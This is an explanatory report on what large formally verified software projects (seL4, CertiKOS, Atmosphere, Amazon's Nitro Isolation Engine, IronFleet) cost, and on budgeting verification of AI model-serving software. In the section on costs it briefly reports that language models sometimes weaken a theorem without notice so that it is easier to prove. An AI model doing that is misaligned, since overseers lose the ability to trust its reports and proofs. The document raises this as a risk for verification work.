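# What large verified software projects have cost, and how to budget the verification of AI infrastructure

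## What formal verification provides and what has to be paid for

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, checked by a computer, to establish that a program meets a written specification, which states precisely what the program must do or must never do. Testing tries a program on some inputs, while a proof holds for every input the specification covers. Engineers have verified compilers, cryptographic libraries, parts of aircraft software and kernels (the cores of operating systems). The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel whose first proof dates from 2009.

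AI companies run their models on ordinary software called the model-serving stack, which handles everything between a user's request and the running model. It includes an operating system, a layer that isolates customers from one another, device drivers, cryptography, access control, a scheduler and the tensor code that does the arithmetic. Some faults in this software would expose customers' data or the model's weights, the numbers that a developer spends heavily to train. Whether to prove parts of it correct depends largely on cost, and published costs are hard to compare because projects prove different things and count different kinds of work.

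### One function, three kinds of evidence

The C function below adds a piece of text to a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory. The buffer holds `cap` bytes, and earlier text fills `used` of them. The function puts a comma before the new text and a zero byte after it, so a text of `len` bytes needs `len + 2` bytes of room. The function should refuse any text that does not fit.

```c
size_t append(char *buf, size_t cap, size_t used,
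              const char *src, size_t len)
{
    if (len > cap - 2 - used) return used;   /* no room: refuse */
    buf[used] = ',';
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        buf[used + 1 + i] = src[i];
    buf[used + 1 + len] = '\0';
    return used + 1 + len;
}
```

The check is wrong because lengths in C are unsigned numbers, which cannot go below zero, so a subtraction that should give −1 gives the largest 64-bit number instead. This happens once earlier calls have filled the buffer exactly, so that `used` equals `cap - 1`. From then on, text of any length passes the check, and the function writes past the end of the buffer. Linux had this mistake in the code that reads options for mounting file systems, and the Linux kernel's *vfs* patch fixed it by removing the subtraction. GCVE's *CVE-2022-0185*, the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, lists it as exploited by attackers.

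Someone testing `append` would probably start from an empty buffer and try a short text, an empty one, one that just fits and one that is a byte too long. All four give the right result. The fault appears only on a second call, after the first has left no byte free. A careful tester might think of that, but no tester can try everything. Dijkstra calculated in *Notes on Structured Programming* that trying every pair of inputs on one circuit for multiplying 27-bit numbers would take more than 10,000 years.

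Heavy automated testing catches many faults but can still miss some. Security researchers have long tested the video library FFmpeg with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an FFmpeg fault that occurs only when a single video frame is cut into 65,536 slices, where real video has a handful. Every fuzzer had missed it since 2010. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, but never with the value that breaks it. An AI model found it, and several hundred runs over FFmpeg, costing roughly ten thousand dollars, found several more. At that price, AI bug-hunting is a serious competitor for the money a proof would take, but it can't show that no such fault remains.

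Certification is a different kind of evidence, in which an outside body assesses a product against a published standard. For `append`, the assessor would look for a written requirement, a trace from the requirement to the code, and test results, all of which could be in order despite the fault. The seL4 project, which has an interest in the comparison, has described how much proof the main standards require. Common Criteria, the international standard for computer security, requires formal models of the security policy, the functions and the design at its highest level, EAL 7, but accepts an informal mapping from the design to the code, which is where the fault in `append` lies. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, recommends formal verification for its two highest risk classes, but a team can satisfy the recommendation by testing if the specification is formal. Certification also covers matters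 that a proof cannot, such as how the supplier supports the product over its life.

A proof starts from a specification. One for `append` has assumptions, which the caller must respect, and promises, which the function must keep:

- **Assumptions:** `buf` has `cap` writable bytes and `src` has `len` readable ones; the two do not overlap; `used` is less than `cap`.
- **If `used + len + 2` is at most `cap`,** in ordinary arithmetic where numbers never wrap round: the comma, the text and the zero byte follow the first `used` bytes, and the function returns `used + len + 1`.
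- **Otherwise:** the function returns `used` and leaves the buffer as it was.
- **Always:** the function changes no other memory, the first `used` bytes included.

A proof that the faulty code keeps these promises fails at `used = cap - 1`, where the check does not imply that the writes land inside the buffer. Replacing the check with `used + len + 2 > cap` fixes that case. The new sum can still overflow if `len` is close to the largest 64-bit number, which few reviewers would have pointed out. The proof therefore succeeds only after someone excludes such lengths in the specification or writes the check another way.

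Formal verification guarantees only what the specification states. In 2008 a user of Frama-C, a verification tool for C, could not verify a simple array copy. A developer, Yannick (2008), replied that the next version would treat the two arrays as separate by default, after which the proof succeeded. Without that assumption, writing to one array might alter the other. A contract in the same exchange on the Frama-C-discuss mailing list includes the assumption and specifies that the two arrays are equal at the end. A function that filled both arrays with zeros would satisfy this contract, because it does not forbid changes to the source.

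### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof is a chain of small steps, each applying one rule of logic to statements already established. A proof checker is a program that accepts the chain only if every step follows a rule. A short proof can cover an enormous number of cases, as the loop in `append` shows. The person writing the proof supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true on every round. Here the invariant is that after `i` rounds, the first `i` bytes of the text are in place. This is true before the first round, and if it is true after `i` rounds, it is true after `i + 1`. When the loop stops, `i` equals `len`, so the whole text is in place, whatever the value of `len`.

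It makes no difference who or what wrote the proof. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a user has to trust the specification and the checker, but can ignore the language model that produced everything else.

In practice the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a proof to mean anything, also includes the models of the programming language, the hardware and the environment. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, some 1,200 lines of boot code, cache management, hardware that behaves as modelled, and devices that either do not write to memory directly or do so correctly. The last item matters for AI servers because their accelerators write to memory directly. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including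 boot code and hardware assumptions.

Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used system for writing proofs, fixed a fault that let a malicious program get a proof of "false" accepted, and any theorem follows from "false". The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* records that a bogus result about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, also passed a week-old version of a second, independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Only someone who bypassed Lean's normal interface could trigger the fault, so it is unlikely to affect an honest proof, but it is more of a concern when an untrusted AI agent writes the proof.

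### Proof assistants and automated verifiers

People write these proofs with two kinds of tool, and the costs differ. With an automated verifier such as Dafny, Verus or Frama-C, the programmer writes the specification and the invariants into the source code as annotations. As *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) explains, the tool then generates proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all hold for the code to be correct, and sends them to a prover. The prover is usually a solver such as Z3, which searches for a proof without help. When the search fails, the programmer adds hints and tries again. Such a tool can easily verify `append`.

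In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, the programmer states a theorem and builds its proof interactively, with commands that break each goal into simpler goals. According to *AutoSpec* (2026), the logic behind solver-based tools limits what they can prove, while proof assistants can express far more but require expertise and manual effort. *AlgoVeri* (2026) notes that a solver is a massive program with a known history of bugs, while trust in a proof assistant rests on a small checker.

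The division between interactive and automated tools is not sharp. *RAIN* (2026) describes "hammers", add-ons that pass a goal from a proof assistant to outside solvers and then rebuild the answer as a proof the assistant can check. A project may also use both kinds of tool. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel's proof was mostly interactive, but that early trials make automated verification look feasible for the operating-system components on top of it, most of which have fewer than 500 lines. An estimator who borrows a cost figure needs to know which kind of tool it applies to.

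### What a proof can be about

Two programs can both be called "verified" and have very different guarantees. The weakest property in common use is the absence of crashes, such as dividing by zero or following a null pointer. Memory safety means that the program never reads or writes memory it should not, which rules out the overflow in `append`. Most people consider it a stronger property, though neither implies the other, since a memory-safe program can halt with an error and a program can overwrite neighbouring data without crashing.

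Functional correctness, the property that a program's behaviour matches a full specification of its function, is much stronger. A version of `append` that refused every text would never crash or touch the wrong memory, but it would be useless, and only the full specification excludes it. If the proof's assumptions hold, functional correctness also implies the weaker properties. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and memory leaks among the faults that the kernel's correctness proof excludes.

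Security properties such as isolation concern a whole system. Isolation means that nothing one program does can alter another's data, reveal its secrets to the first program or interfere with its resources. A kernel can be functionally correct and still lack isolation if its specification permits a leak. Heiser makes this point about seL4, whose developers also proved that the specification ensures integrity, confidentiality and availability, and that these properties carry over to the code. The theorems hold only if whoever configures the system gives isolated components no write access to each other, and the confidentiality theorem does not cover secrets that leak through timing.

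Proving these properties of the software around an AI model doesn't establish anything about the model's own behaviour. Correct tensor code performs the right arithmetic on the weights, but the resulting answer may still be false or harmful. A verified isolation layer keeps the model out of memory it isn't authorised to access, but the model can still send harmful text through the channel its operators gave it. Nobody has a formal specification of a good answer that a set of weights could be proved to meet. How much these proofs help with AI safety therefore depends on which failures are of concern.

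### What has to be paid for

The proof is only one part of the work of verification. Most of the other parts take almost no effort for a function as small as `append`, but this isn't true for a kernel or a network service.

| Item | For `append` | For a kernel or a service |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | About a dozen lines | A precise account of every operation, and people to check that it matches what users expect |
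| Models of hardware and environment | The rules of C, which the tool already contains | Processor, memory, interrupts, devices, network |
| Invariants | One, for the loop | Facts about every shared data structure that hold whenever the system runs |
| Redesign of the code | One changed line | Smaller modules, fewer features, removal of unsafe parts |
| Proof | A short solver run | For most past projects, the bulk of the labour |
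| Tools | An existing verifier | Sometimes a new proof framework |
| Checking time | Negligible | Machine time and waiting, on every change |
| Maintenance | Only if the function changes | Repair of proofs after changes to the code, the compiler or the hardware model |

Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the effort to verify. The specification is also the part that most needs human review once AI writes the proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes weaken a theorem without notice to make it easier to prove.

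In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) still described writing the proof as the dominant cost in industrial projects such as seL4, with human effort as the bottleneck. AI agents are changing that, but they don't affect every part of the work equally. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026), agents wrote the proofs for xv6, a small teaching kernel. People still had to lay out a new proof framework that reaches down to the hardware, and they were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as the text of the paper. Although xv6 was not built with verification in mind, it needed little redesign, with only a few minor changes beyond fixes for the bugs found.

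Headline cost figures rarely include the time spent checking proofs or the work of maintaining them. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of practitioners in industry and academia, calls slow solvers a critical hurdle and recommends splitting proofs into smaller components. It also calls for tools that repair an old proof after a change, which may be easier than finding a new one. *RAIN* notes that until such tools are dependable, keeping large proofs valid takes expert time.

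Verified software still needs tests, so a budget has to include them. The seL4 project runs hundreds of tests on every code change. They cover the unverified configurations and the hardware interfaces that the proof assumes are correct. Some also test the specification itself, to confirm that the kernel's interface is what the developers intended.

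## Reading a reported cost: the seL4 kernel

seL4 has the best-documented costs of any large verified program, yet its price circulates as 25, 20, 12 or 11 person-years, where a person-year is one person working full time for a year. All four figures come from the team itself, which worked at NICTA, an Australian research institute. They differ because each counts a different part of the work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, published the fullest breakdown, and where other sources disagree theirs is the account to use.

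### What the team proved

The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The research group Trustworthy Systems reports on its own *Proof Statistics* page that the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines, all but the boot code.

The team proved functional correctness using three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in Isabelle, describes what each operation does but not how. It lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, choose any program that is ready to run. The executable specification, 13,000 lines, defines how each operation works. Its scheduler searches the queues in order of priority and takes turns among programs of equal priority. Developers wrote this layer as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The third layer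 is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand because Haskell needs a run-time system much bigger than the kernel and, as Heiser and his co-authors explain, automatic translation would have removed most opportunities to optimize the code for speed.

Two proofs connect the layers. Each defines when a state of the lower layer matches a state of the upper one. It then shows that for every step the lower layer can take from matching states, the upper layer has a step after which the states match again. Together, the proofs show that the C code follows the abstract specification. The model allows user programs to do anything, so this result holds for malicious programs too.

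The first proof took 8 person-years and about 110,000 lines, and the second took just under 3 person-years and 55,000 lines. About 80% of the effort on the first proof went into invariants that span the whole kernel. Deleting an object is one example. The kernel must not reuse a block of memory while anything still refers to it, but searching all of memory each time would be slow, so the code makes one quick pointer comparison instead. According to the 2009 paper that Heiser co-wrote, proving that this comparison is enough requires a chain of invariants about which objects may refer to which. The team then had to prove that every other operation in the kernel preserves each of them.

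By the time of the second proof, the design was sound, and the remaining defects were mostly typos and misreadings of the specification. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144, many serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### Where 25, 20 and 11 come from

In the slides *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs*, Heiser (2009) divided the effort into a few large items. Klein and colleagues later divided it more finely.

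| Work | Person-years, 2009 slides | Person-years, 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Specifications and kernel-specific proof | 12 | 11.5 |
| Reusable tools and libraries | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 24.2, rounded to 25 | 22.7 |

The total of 25 person-years therefore covers everything, including, Klein adds in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, exploratory work and models that the team never used in the final proof. The figure of 20 leaves out designing and writing the kernel but includes the tools, among them a formal model of C, proof automation and libraries of facts about such things as machine arithmetic. Without the tools, the two proofs took 11 person-years. The specifications took another seven person-months, which brings the total to 11.5, and the rounder early count gives 12.

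The abstract specification took four person-months, less than 2% of the total. This probably understates the effort, because the first proof led to some 300 changes to the specification, and the time spent on those was presumably counted as proof.

After 2009 the team kept adding theorems. Verifying a fast route for messages between programs took 0.4 person-years, proving integrity and confidentiality took 4.1, and proving that the compiled program matches the C code took 2. Developing a language for describing which program holds which access rights, and linking it to the specification, took another 2. These additions bring the total to about 31 person-years, a figure that is rarely quoted.

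The numbers in the table are less exact than they look. Klein and colleagues counted each contributor's effort week by week for only some of the later proofs. They describe the rest, including all of the 22.7, as rough, conservative estimates.

A cost figure is easy to misread when it is quoted without its scope. In 2012 a trade article claimed that verified development costs around 25 times as much as development with no verification, testing or quality control. On the seL4 mailing list, Toby (2015), a NICTA researcher, suggested that the writer may have compared the 25 person-years then in circulation with an old rule of thumb of about one person-year for a simple kernel.

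### From person-years to dollars per line

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the whole 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of code. For 8,700 lines, that is about $3.15 million, or roughly $139,000 per person-year.

Klein's earlier paper gave the same project's cost as $700 a line for all 25 person-years, and less than $350 a line for the 12 spent on the kernel. Those figures imply about $250,000 per person-year, and the $6 million total in Heiser's slides implies nearly the same. The published cost of the kernel fell by half within a few years, although the work had long been finished. About a tenth of the difference comes from counting fewer person-years, and the rest from a lower labour rate.

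The table below shows the cost per line, recalculated for different scopes and labour rates and rounded to the nearest ten dollars. The last column assumes a rate of $300,000 per person-year, including overheads, to put projects on one scale. No project published this rate.

| Work counted | Person-years | At $139,000 | At $250,000 | At $300,000 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two kernel proofs only | 11 | $180 | $320 | $380 |
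| Kernel, specifications and kernel proofs | 13.7 | $220 | $390 | $470 |
| The same, plus tools and libraries | 22.7 | $360 | $650 | $780 |
| The same, plus all later proofs | 31.2 | $500 | $900 | $1,080 |
| Predicted repeat by the same team | 8 | $130 | $230 | $280 |

The money actually spent on this one kernel comes to between $180 and $1,080 a line, depending on which row is used, and each figure is defensible. A team budgeting from these figures should start from the 13.7 person-years if it can reuse existing tools for its language, and from the 22.7 if it has to build its own framework.

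These figures divide by all 8,700 lines, as the published ones do, but the proof covers only 7,500 of them. Dividing by verified lines instead raises every entry by 16%, so $470 becomes about $550 and $780 becomes about $910.

The best-known cost figure for seL4 is "under $400 a line". Heiser's blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) gives this as the total cost without one-off investments in tools and libraries, and cites the 2014 paper. But the paper's $362 includes the tools. The work that the post describes would cost about $220 a line at the paper's labour rate and $390 at Klein's earlier rate. Both are under $400, so the post's claim is true, though not for the reason it gives.

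*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), from the defence contractor General Dynamics and NICTA, attributes the $362 to "the correctness proof", but that figure also covers designing and writing the kernel. Klein and Heiser co-wrote the paper, so even people who know the project well can misstate what the figure covers.

A similar problem affects the claim that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software. Klein and colleagues reach it by comparing 8 person-years with 4, and both figures are estimates. The 4 comes from SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines of code. The 8 is the team's reasonable forecast for building and verifying a similar kernel with the tools it already had. The team actually spent 22.7 person-years, nearly six times the SLOCCount estimate and about ten times the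 2.2 spent designing and writing the kernel itself.

### Why the proof-to-code ratio misleads

Many papers compare verified systems by their proof-to-code ratio, the lines of proof divided by the lines of verified code. Heiser called this ratio "a meaningless metric" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025). The usual figure for seL4 is 20 to 1, and the figures reported for newer systems are often 5 or 10 to 1, which looks like progress if the ratio is taken at face value.

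His main example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output has the same length as the input and is in increasing order, a function that ignores the values in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules this out, but still lets the function turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification has to say that each number occurs equally often in both lists. The sorting code is the same in all three cases, but each stronger specification needs a longer proof, which raises the ratio of proof to code.

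Heiser therefore also compared proof size with specification size. Besides seL4, his table included CertiKOS, another kernel; SeKVM, a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines); and Ironclad, which its developers verified with the automated tool Dafny.

| System | Code (thousand lines) | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
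| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

seL4 has by far the longest specification, which goes some way to explaining its long proof. Heiser's second objection is that comparing ratios makes sense only when the two quantities grow in step, and proof size seems to grow roughly with the square of the specification.

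Heiser has a stake in the argument because he led the group behind seL4, which has the worst ratio of proof to code in his table. His alternative doesn't fit all of his data either. seL4's specification is three and a half times as long as that of CertiKOS. If proofs grew with the square of specification length, seL4's proof should be about twelve times as long, but it is less than twice as long. He calls the CertiKOS proof surprisingly large for its specification, and warns that there are too few systems to conclude much.

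His case against the ratio is still convincing, and his own earlier work supports it. The 2016 post describes BilbyFS, a file system for flash storage that the group wrote in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C together with a proof that the C is correct. The group verified two of its operations, which came to 500 lines of code and 7,500 lines of proof, or 15 to 1. That is only a fifth below seL4's ratio. Yet the effort per thousand lines fell from 1.4 person-years to 0.6, a drop of more than half. An estimator who relied on the ratio would have missed most of the saving. (In 2016 Heiser still listed a lower ratio as one of two ways to cut costs.)

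Lines of proof are a better guide to effort within a single project. The first seL4 proof came to about 14,000 lines per person-year and the second to about 18,000, which is close enough for the same team to make a rough forecast with the same tools. The ratio is misleading for a project with a different specification or a different kind of tool.

### Checking a figure before borrowing it

Five questions settle most of what a published cost means. The answers for seL4 describe the original project, which ended in July 2009.

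| Question | seL4 |
|---|---|
| How many lines of code, and how many does the proof cover? | 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 |
| What property did the team prove? | Functional correctness of the C code, on one processor core |
| How much effort or money, and how did anyone measure it? | 22.7 person-years, by rough estimate |
| What does the figure include? | Kernel design, code, specifications, proof, tools; no later proofs or upkeep |
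| What does a user still have to trust? | Compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache handling, hardware |

The later proof about the compiled program was meant to remove the assumption that the compiler is correct. It took 2 person-years, which would cost $600,000 at the assumed rate. A cheaper project may have left an assumption like this in place.

The most common distortion is leaving out the work on tools, and the omission can be easy to miss. In his 2026 article, Heiser gives the effort as 11 person-years, excluding reusable frameworks, and the proof as 200,000 lines, which includes those frameworks and automatically generated proofs. The proof size that corresponds to the 11 person-years is about 165,000 lines.

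Calendar time is easy to mistake for effort, but converting one to the other requires knowing how many people worked on the project and how much of their time they spent on it. The design and the correctness proof ran from April 2005 to July 2009, a little over four years, with about five people working on average. The proof about the compiled program took 20 months but only 2 person-years, because its two contributors were also doing other work. One engineer verified the fast message route part-time over seven months, which took five person-months.

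Some projects cost less because they proved less. Klein points to Verve, a small operating system whose developers proved only type and memory safety, at much lower cost. Green Hills, which makes operating systems for aircraft and defence, obtained a proof that its INTEGRITY kernel keeps programs' data apart. That proof covers a handwritten model of the kernel, and only a careful informal argument connects the model to the code.

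A strong property can also look cheap to prove because most of the work was done in an earlier proof. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4's security proofs at $78 a line. (At the rate behind the $362, the 4.1 person-years these proofs took would come to about $65 a line, so the two figures were not calculated on quite the same basis.) The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months because the team could reason about the short abstract specification and rely on the correctness proof to extend the result to the C code. They estimate that working directly on the C would have taken about ten times as long. A budget of $78 a line for security is therefore too small unless the correctness proof has already been paid for.

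Effort figures are hardest to find for projects that stopped. In the late 1970s the team behind UCLA Secure Unix spent 5 person-years and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the implementation proofs. The designers of another early system, PSOS, never completed any substantial proof about its code. The later Verisoft XT project abandoned its attempt to prove the functional correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, and demonstrated its techniques on a tiny hypervisor built for the purpose. Klein and colleagues mention all three projects in their survey of related work but give an effort figure only for UCLA Secure Unix. Lists of effort per line leave such projects out, because a project without a finished proof has no verified lines to divide by. An average from those lists is therefore too low a forecast for a team that has yet to start, and the team's budget needs to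 allow for the chance that the proof is never finished.

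## Comparable projects: other kernels, distributed systems and compilers

Other teams have verified systems in far less than the 22.7 person-years that seL4 took. The projects below with effort figures range from two and a half person-months to six person-years. A low figure may reflect a better tool, but it may also reflect a simpler program, a weaker property or work that others had already done. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* cites a survey of 32 verified systems in real use. The largest covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines, and verification took dedicated expert teams several person-years.

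The table compares eleven projects on the five questions, nearly all from before AI agents could write such proofs. Dollar figures use the assumed rate of $300,000 per person-year, and cost per line counts only verified lines. seL4 cost about $550 a line excluding its tools and $910 including them. Some rows give the size of the proof or the checking time instead of labour, and neither converts reliably into money.

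| Project | Verified code | Property proved | Effort | What the figure covers | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS, multicore kernel | 6,500 lines | Functional correctness; every system call returns | 4 person-years, $1.2 million, $185 a line | Single-core kernel, concurrency framework, new features | Boot code, some drivers, assembler, simplified memory model |
| Atmosphere, kernel in Rust | 6,000 lines | Functional correctness; isolation in one example configuration | 1.5 person-years, $450,000, $75 a line | Verified parts only | Rust compiler, verifier, boot loader, 3,000 lines of Rust |
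| Verve, small operating system | 1,400 instructions | Type and memory safety; correctness of the lowest layer | 9 person-months, $225,000, $160 an instruction | Design, code and proof, with reused garbage collectors | Boot loader, assembler, linker, checkers |
| Hyperkernel, single-core kernel | 50 system calls | Functional correctness | About 15 minutes of solver time | One check of the whole proof | Start-up and assembly code, solver |
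| SeKVM, core of a Linux hypervisor | 3,800 lines | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data | 24,000 lines of proof | Proof only | Hardware and its model |
| Nitro Isolation Engine, Amazon | Core virtual-machine operations | Functional correctness, confidentiality, integrity | 330,000 lines | Models and proofs | Rust compiler, hardware |
| IronFleet, two distributed systems | 5,100 lines | Functional correctness and progress | 3.7 person-years, $1.1 million, $220 a line | Method, code and proof for both | Dafny, C# compiler and runtime, Windows |
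| FSCQ, file system | The whole file system | Functional correctness, including after a crash | About 30,000 lines | Code, specification and proof together | Haskell compiler and runtime, disk model |
| Anvil, cluster controllers | One controller | The cluster reaches and keeps the requested state | 2.5 person-months, $62,500 | One controller | Model of the cluster, verifier, Rust compiler |
| CompCert, C compiler, 2009 | 5,900 lines | Compiled program behaves as the source allows | 3 person-years, $900,000, $150 a line | Compiler and proof | Parser, assembler, linker |
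| CompCert, later releases | A larger compiler | The same | 6 person-years, $1.8 million | All work since the start | Preprocessor, assembler, linker |
| CakeML, compiler for ML | The whole compiler | The same, for the compiler's own machine code too | Over 100,000 lines of proof | Work by several research groups | Processor model, proof checker |

### Kernels

CertiKOS, a Yale kernel that runs on several processor cores at once, took about four person-years, according to *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019). Two went into an earlier single-core kernel, about one into a framework for reasoning about concurrent code, and about one into new features such as support for virtual machines. The figure of two person-years that is sometimes quoted leaves out the single-core kernel. Neither figure includes the work on CompCert, the verified C compiler discussed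 below, which the team adapted to carry its proofs from C down to assembly.

The CertiKOS result is in some ways stronger than seL4's. When a program runs on several cores, another core can change shared memory between any two of its steps, and there are too many possible orderings to examine one by one. The CertiKOS team modelled each operation on shared data as an event in a log. They then proved each thread correct for every sequence of events that the other threads could legally add, so the proof could treat the thread as if it ran alone. Once they had proved a lock correct this way, proofs about code that used it could treat taking the lock as a single step. They also proved that every system call eventually returns.

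While working on the lock, they found a bug that had passed all their tests. Each thread takes a numbered ticket, and the code made it wait while the number being served was lower than its own. Ticket numbers wrap round to zero after about four billion. No number is lower than zero, so the thread with ticket zero would have taken the lock while another thread still held it.

The result is weaker in other ways. The proof assumes that all cores see memory operations in one agreed order, which real x86 processors do not guarantee. The team expects the proof to carry over but says that showing this needs more work. The specification of the system calls is only 450 lines long, compared with 4,900 for seL4. Heiser's comparison lists 1,400 lines, which matches the sum of those 450 and another 943 that model the hardware. CertiKOS is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a kernel with a rich interface,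 though it is a good one for the cost of fine-grained locking.

Atmosphere, written in Rust and verified with Verus, has the lowest cost per line of any kernel in the table. In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that the whole system took under 2.5 person-years, with 1.5 spent on the verified parts and the rest on drivers, boot code and benchmarks. Their later, more detailed account gives about 2 person-years, with 14 months on verified code, and the three versions they describe add up to 22 person-months. The verified code cost between $60 and $90 a line, depending on which figure is used.

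Like the seL4 team, the Atmosphere team proved functional correctness, and the two kernels have similar designs. But Atmosphere's users have to trust much more. They rely on the Rust compiler, on Verus and its solver, on about 3,000 lines of unverified Rust that set up the hardware, and on about 700 lines of logical facts that the team assumed without proof. The seL4 team spent 2 person-years just on removing the need to trust the compiler. Atmosphere also lets only one core run kernel code at a time, which avoids the problem that the CertiKOS team solved. Its isolation proof covers one arrangement of three groups of processes, and a different arrangement would need a similar proof.

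Yang and Hawblitzel spent nine person-months between them on the Verve operating system (*Safe to the Last Instruction*, 2010). They divided it into two layers. The lower layer handles memory, interrupts and devices, and they proved it correct with an automated verifier, but did not prove that its functions always finish. They wrote the upper layer in C#, whose compiler attaches type information to the machine code, and used an existing checker to confirm from this information that the code was safe. This guarantees only that the upper layer never misuses memory or data types, so a scheduler that never ran half its threads would still pass.

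Yang and Hawblitzel also ran into the limits of their trusted base, the unverified components their proofs relied on. After they removed an unverified debugging tool that kept causing faults, every verified feature worked the first time except the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory. The collector's verified code was correct, but the compiler's output lacked information that the linker, which joins compiled files, needed to fill in some addresses.

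### Isolation layers

A cloud provider that wants to keep customers apart can verify a small layer instead of a whole operating system. The closest projects are Hyperkernel, SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine.

A team at the University of Washington designed Hyperkernel in 2017 so that a solver could do nearly all the proof. They based its interface on xv6, the teaching kernel that AI agents later verified in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They changed the interface so that each of the 50 system calls finishes in a bounded number of steps, which shifts some work to the programs that run on the kernel. Chen and colleagues give the example of opening a file. An ordinary kernel picks a free number to identify the open file, but Hyperkernel makes the program supply one because searching for a free number needs a loop. The property proved is about as strong as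 seL4's, but it applies to a more restricted kernel on a single core.

SeKVM is the best precedent for a team that has to keep its existing software. Researchers at Columbia University split KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into a core of 3,800 lines and a much larger remainder with reduced privileges. They proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data whatever the remainder does. The seL4 team added similar security theorems after its correctness proof, but those also cover availability, which SeKVM can't guarantee because its unverified part can refuse to run a machine. Leaving most of KVM outside the proof kept the effort down. Spoq, a later tool that automates more of the translation from C into Rocq, cut the effort of verifying SeKVM by 70%.

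Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is the most relevant of the three for AI servers because it protects paying customers in a commercial cloud. It is a small component, written in Rust, that controls all access to virtual machines' memory on Amazon's Graviton5 servers. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan's December 2025 announcement, put the models and proofs at 260,000 lines of Isabelle. They had reached 330,000 lines by the time the engine became generally available, according to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*.

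Amazon's announcements give no person-years. The seL4 team's first proof and the first release of CompCert both averaged about 14,000 lines per person-year, and CertiKOS about 24,000. At those rates, Amazon's 330,000 lines would take 14 to 24 person-years, or $4 million to $7 million. This is only a guess, since proof style varies and Amazon's engineers built their own proof automation, but it suggests a cost in the millions, closer to seL4's than to Atmosphere's.

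Amazon's team proved strong properties of the engine, including functional correctness, confidentiality, integrity and that operations always finish. The proof covers only part of the engine so far, although Mulligan's announcement said the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) report that it covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults, but not yet PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. AI accelerators usually connect to a server as PCI devices, so the proof doesn't yet cover the part that matters most to an AI company. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware.

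### Storage, distributed systems and cloud services

Microsoft researchers wrote and verified two distributed systems with Dafny in the IronFleet project. One keeps copies of a service in agreement when machines fail, and the other is a key-value store spread over several machines. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel et al., 2015) reports that the method and both systems took about 3.7 person-years. The researchers showed that each system behaves like a simple program on a single machine, even if the network loses, delays or duplicates messages, and that it eventually makes progress if the network behaves well enough. These guarantees are at least as strong as functional correctness for a kernel, though users must trust Windows and the C# compiler and runtime.

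IronFleet cost $220 a line, more than CertiKOS, although its team used an automated verifier. Part of the reason is that the team had to prove both that the protocol is right and that the code follows it. The team also had to invent the method, which a second team could reuse. Others have since rebuilt IronFleet's key-value store in Verus. *Verus* (2024) reports that the developers' case-study systems came to 6,100 lines of code and 31,000 lines of proof, and that the tool checked code 3 to 61 times faster than earlier verifiers, with less effort.

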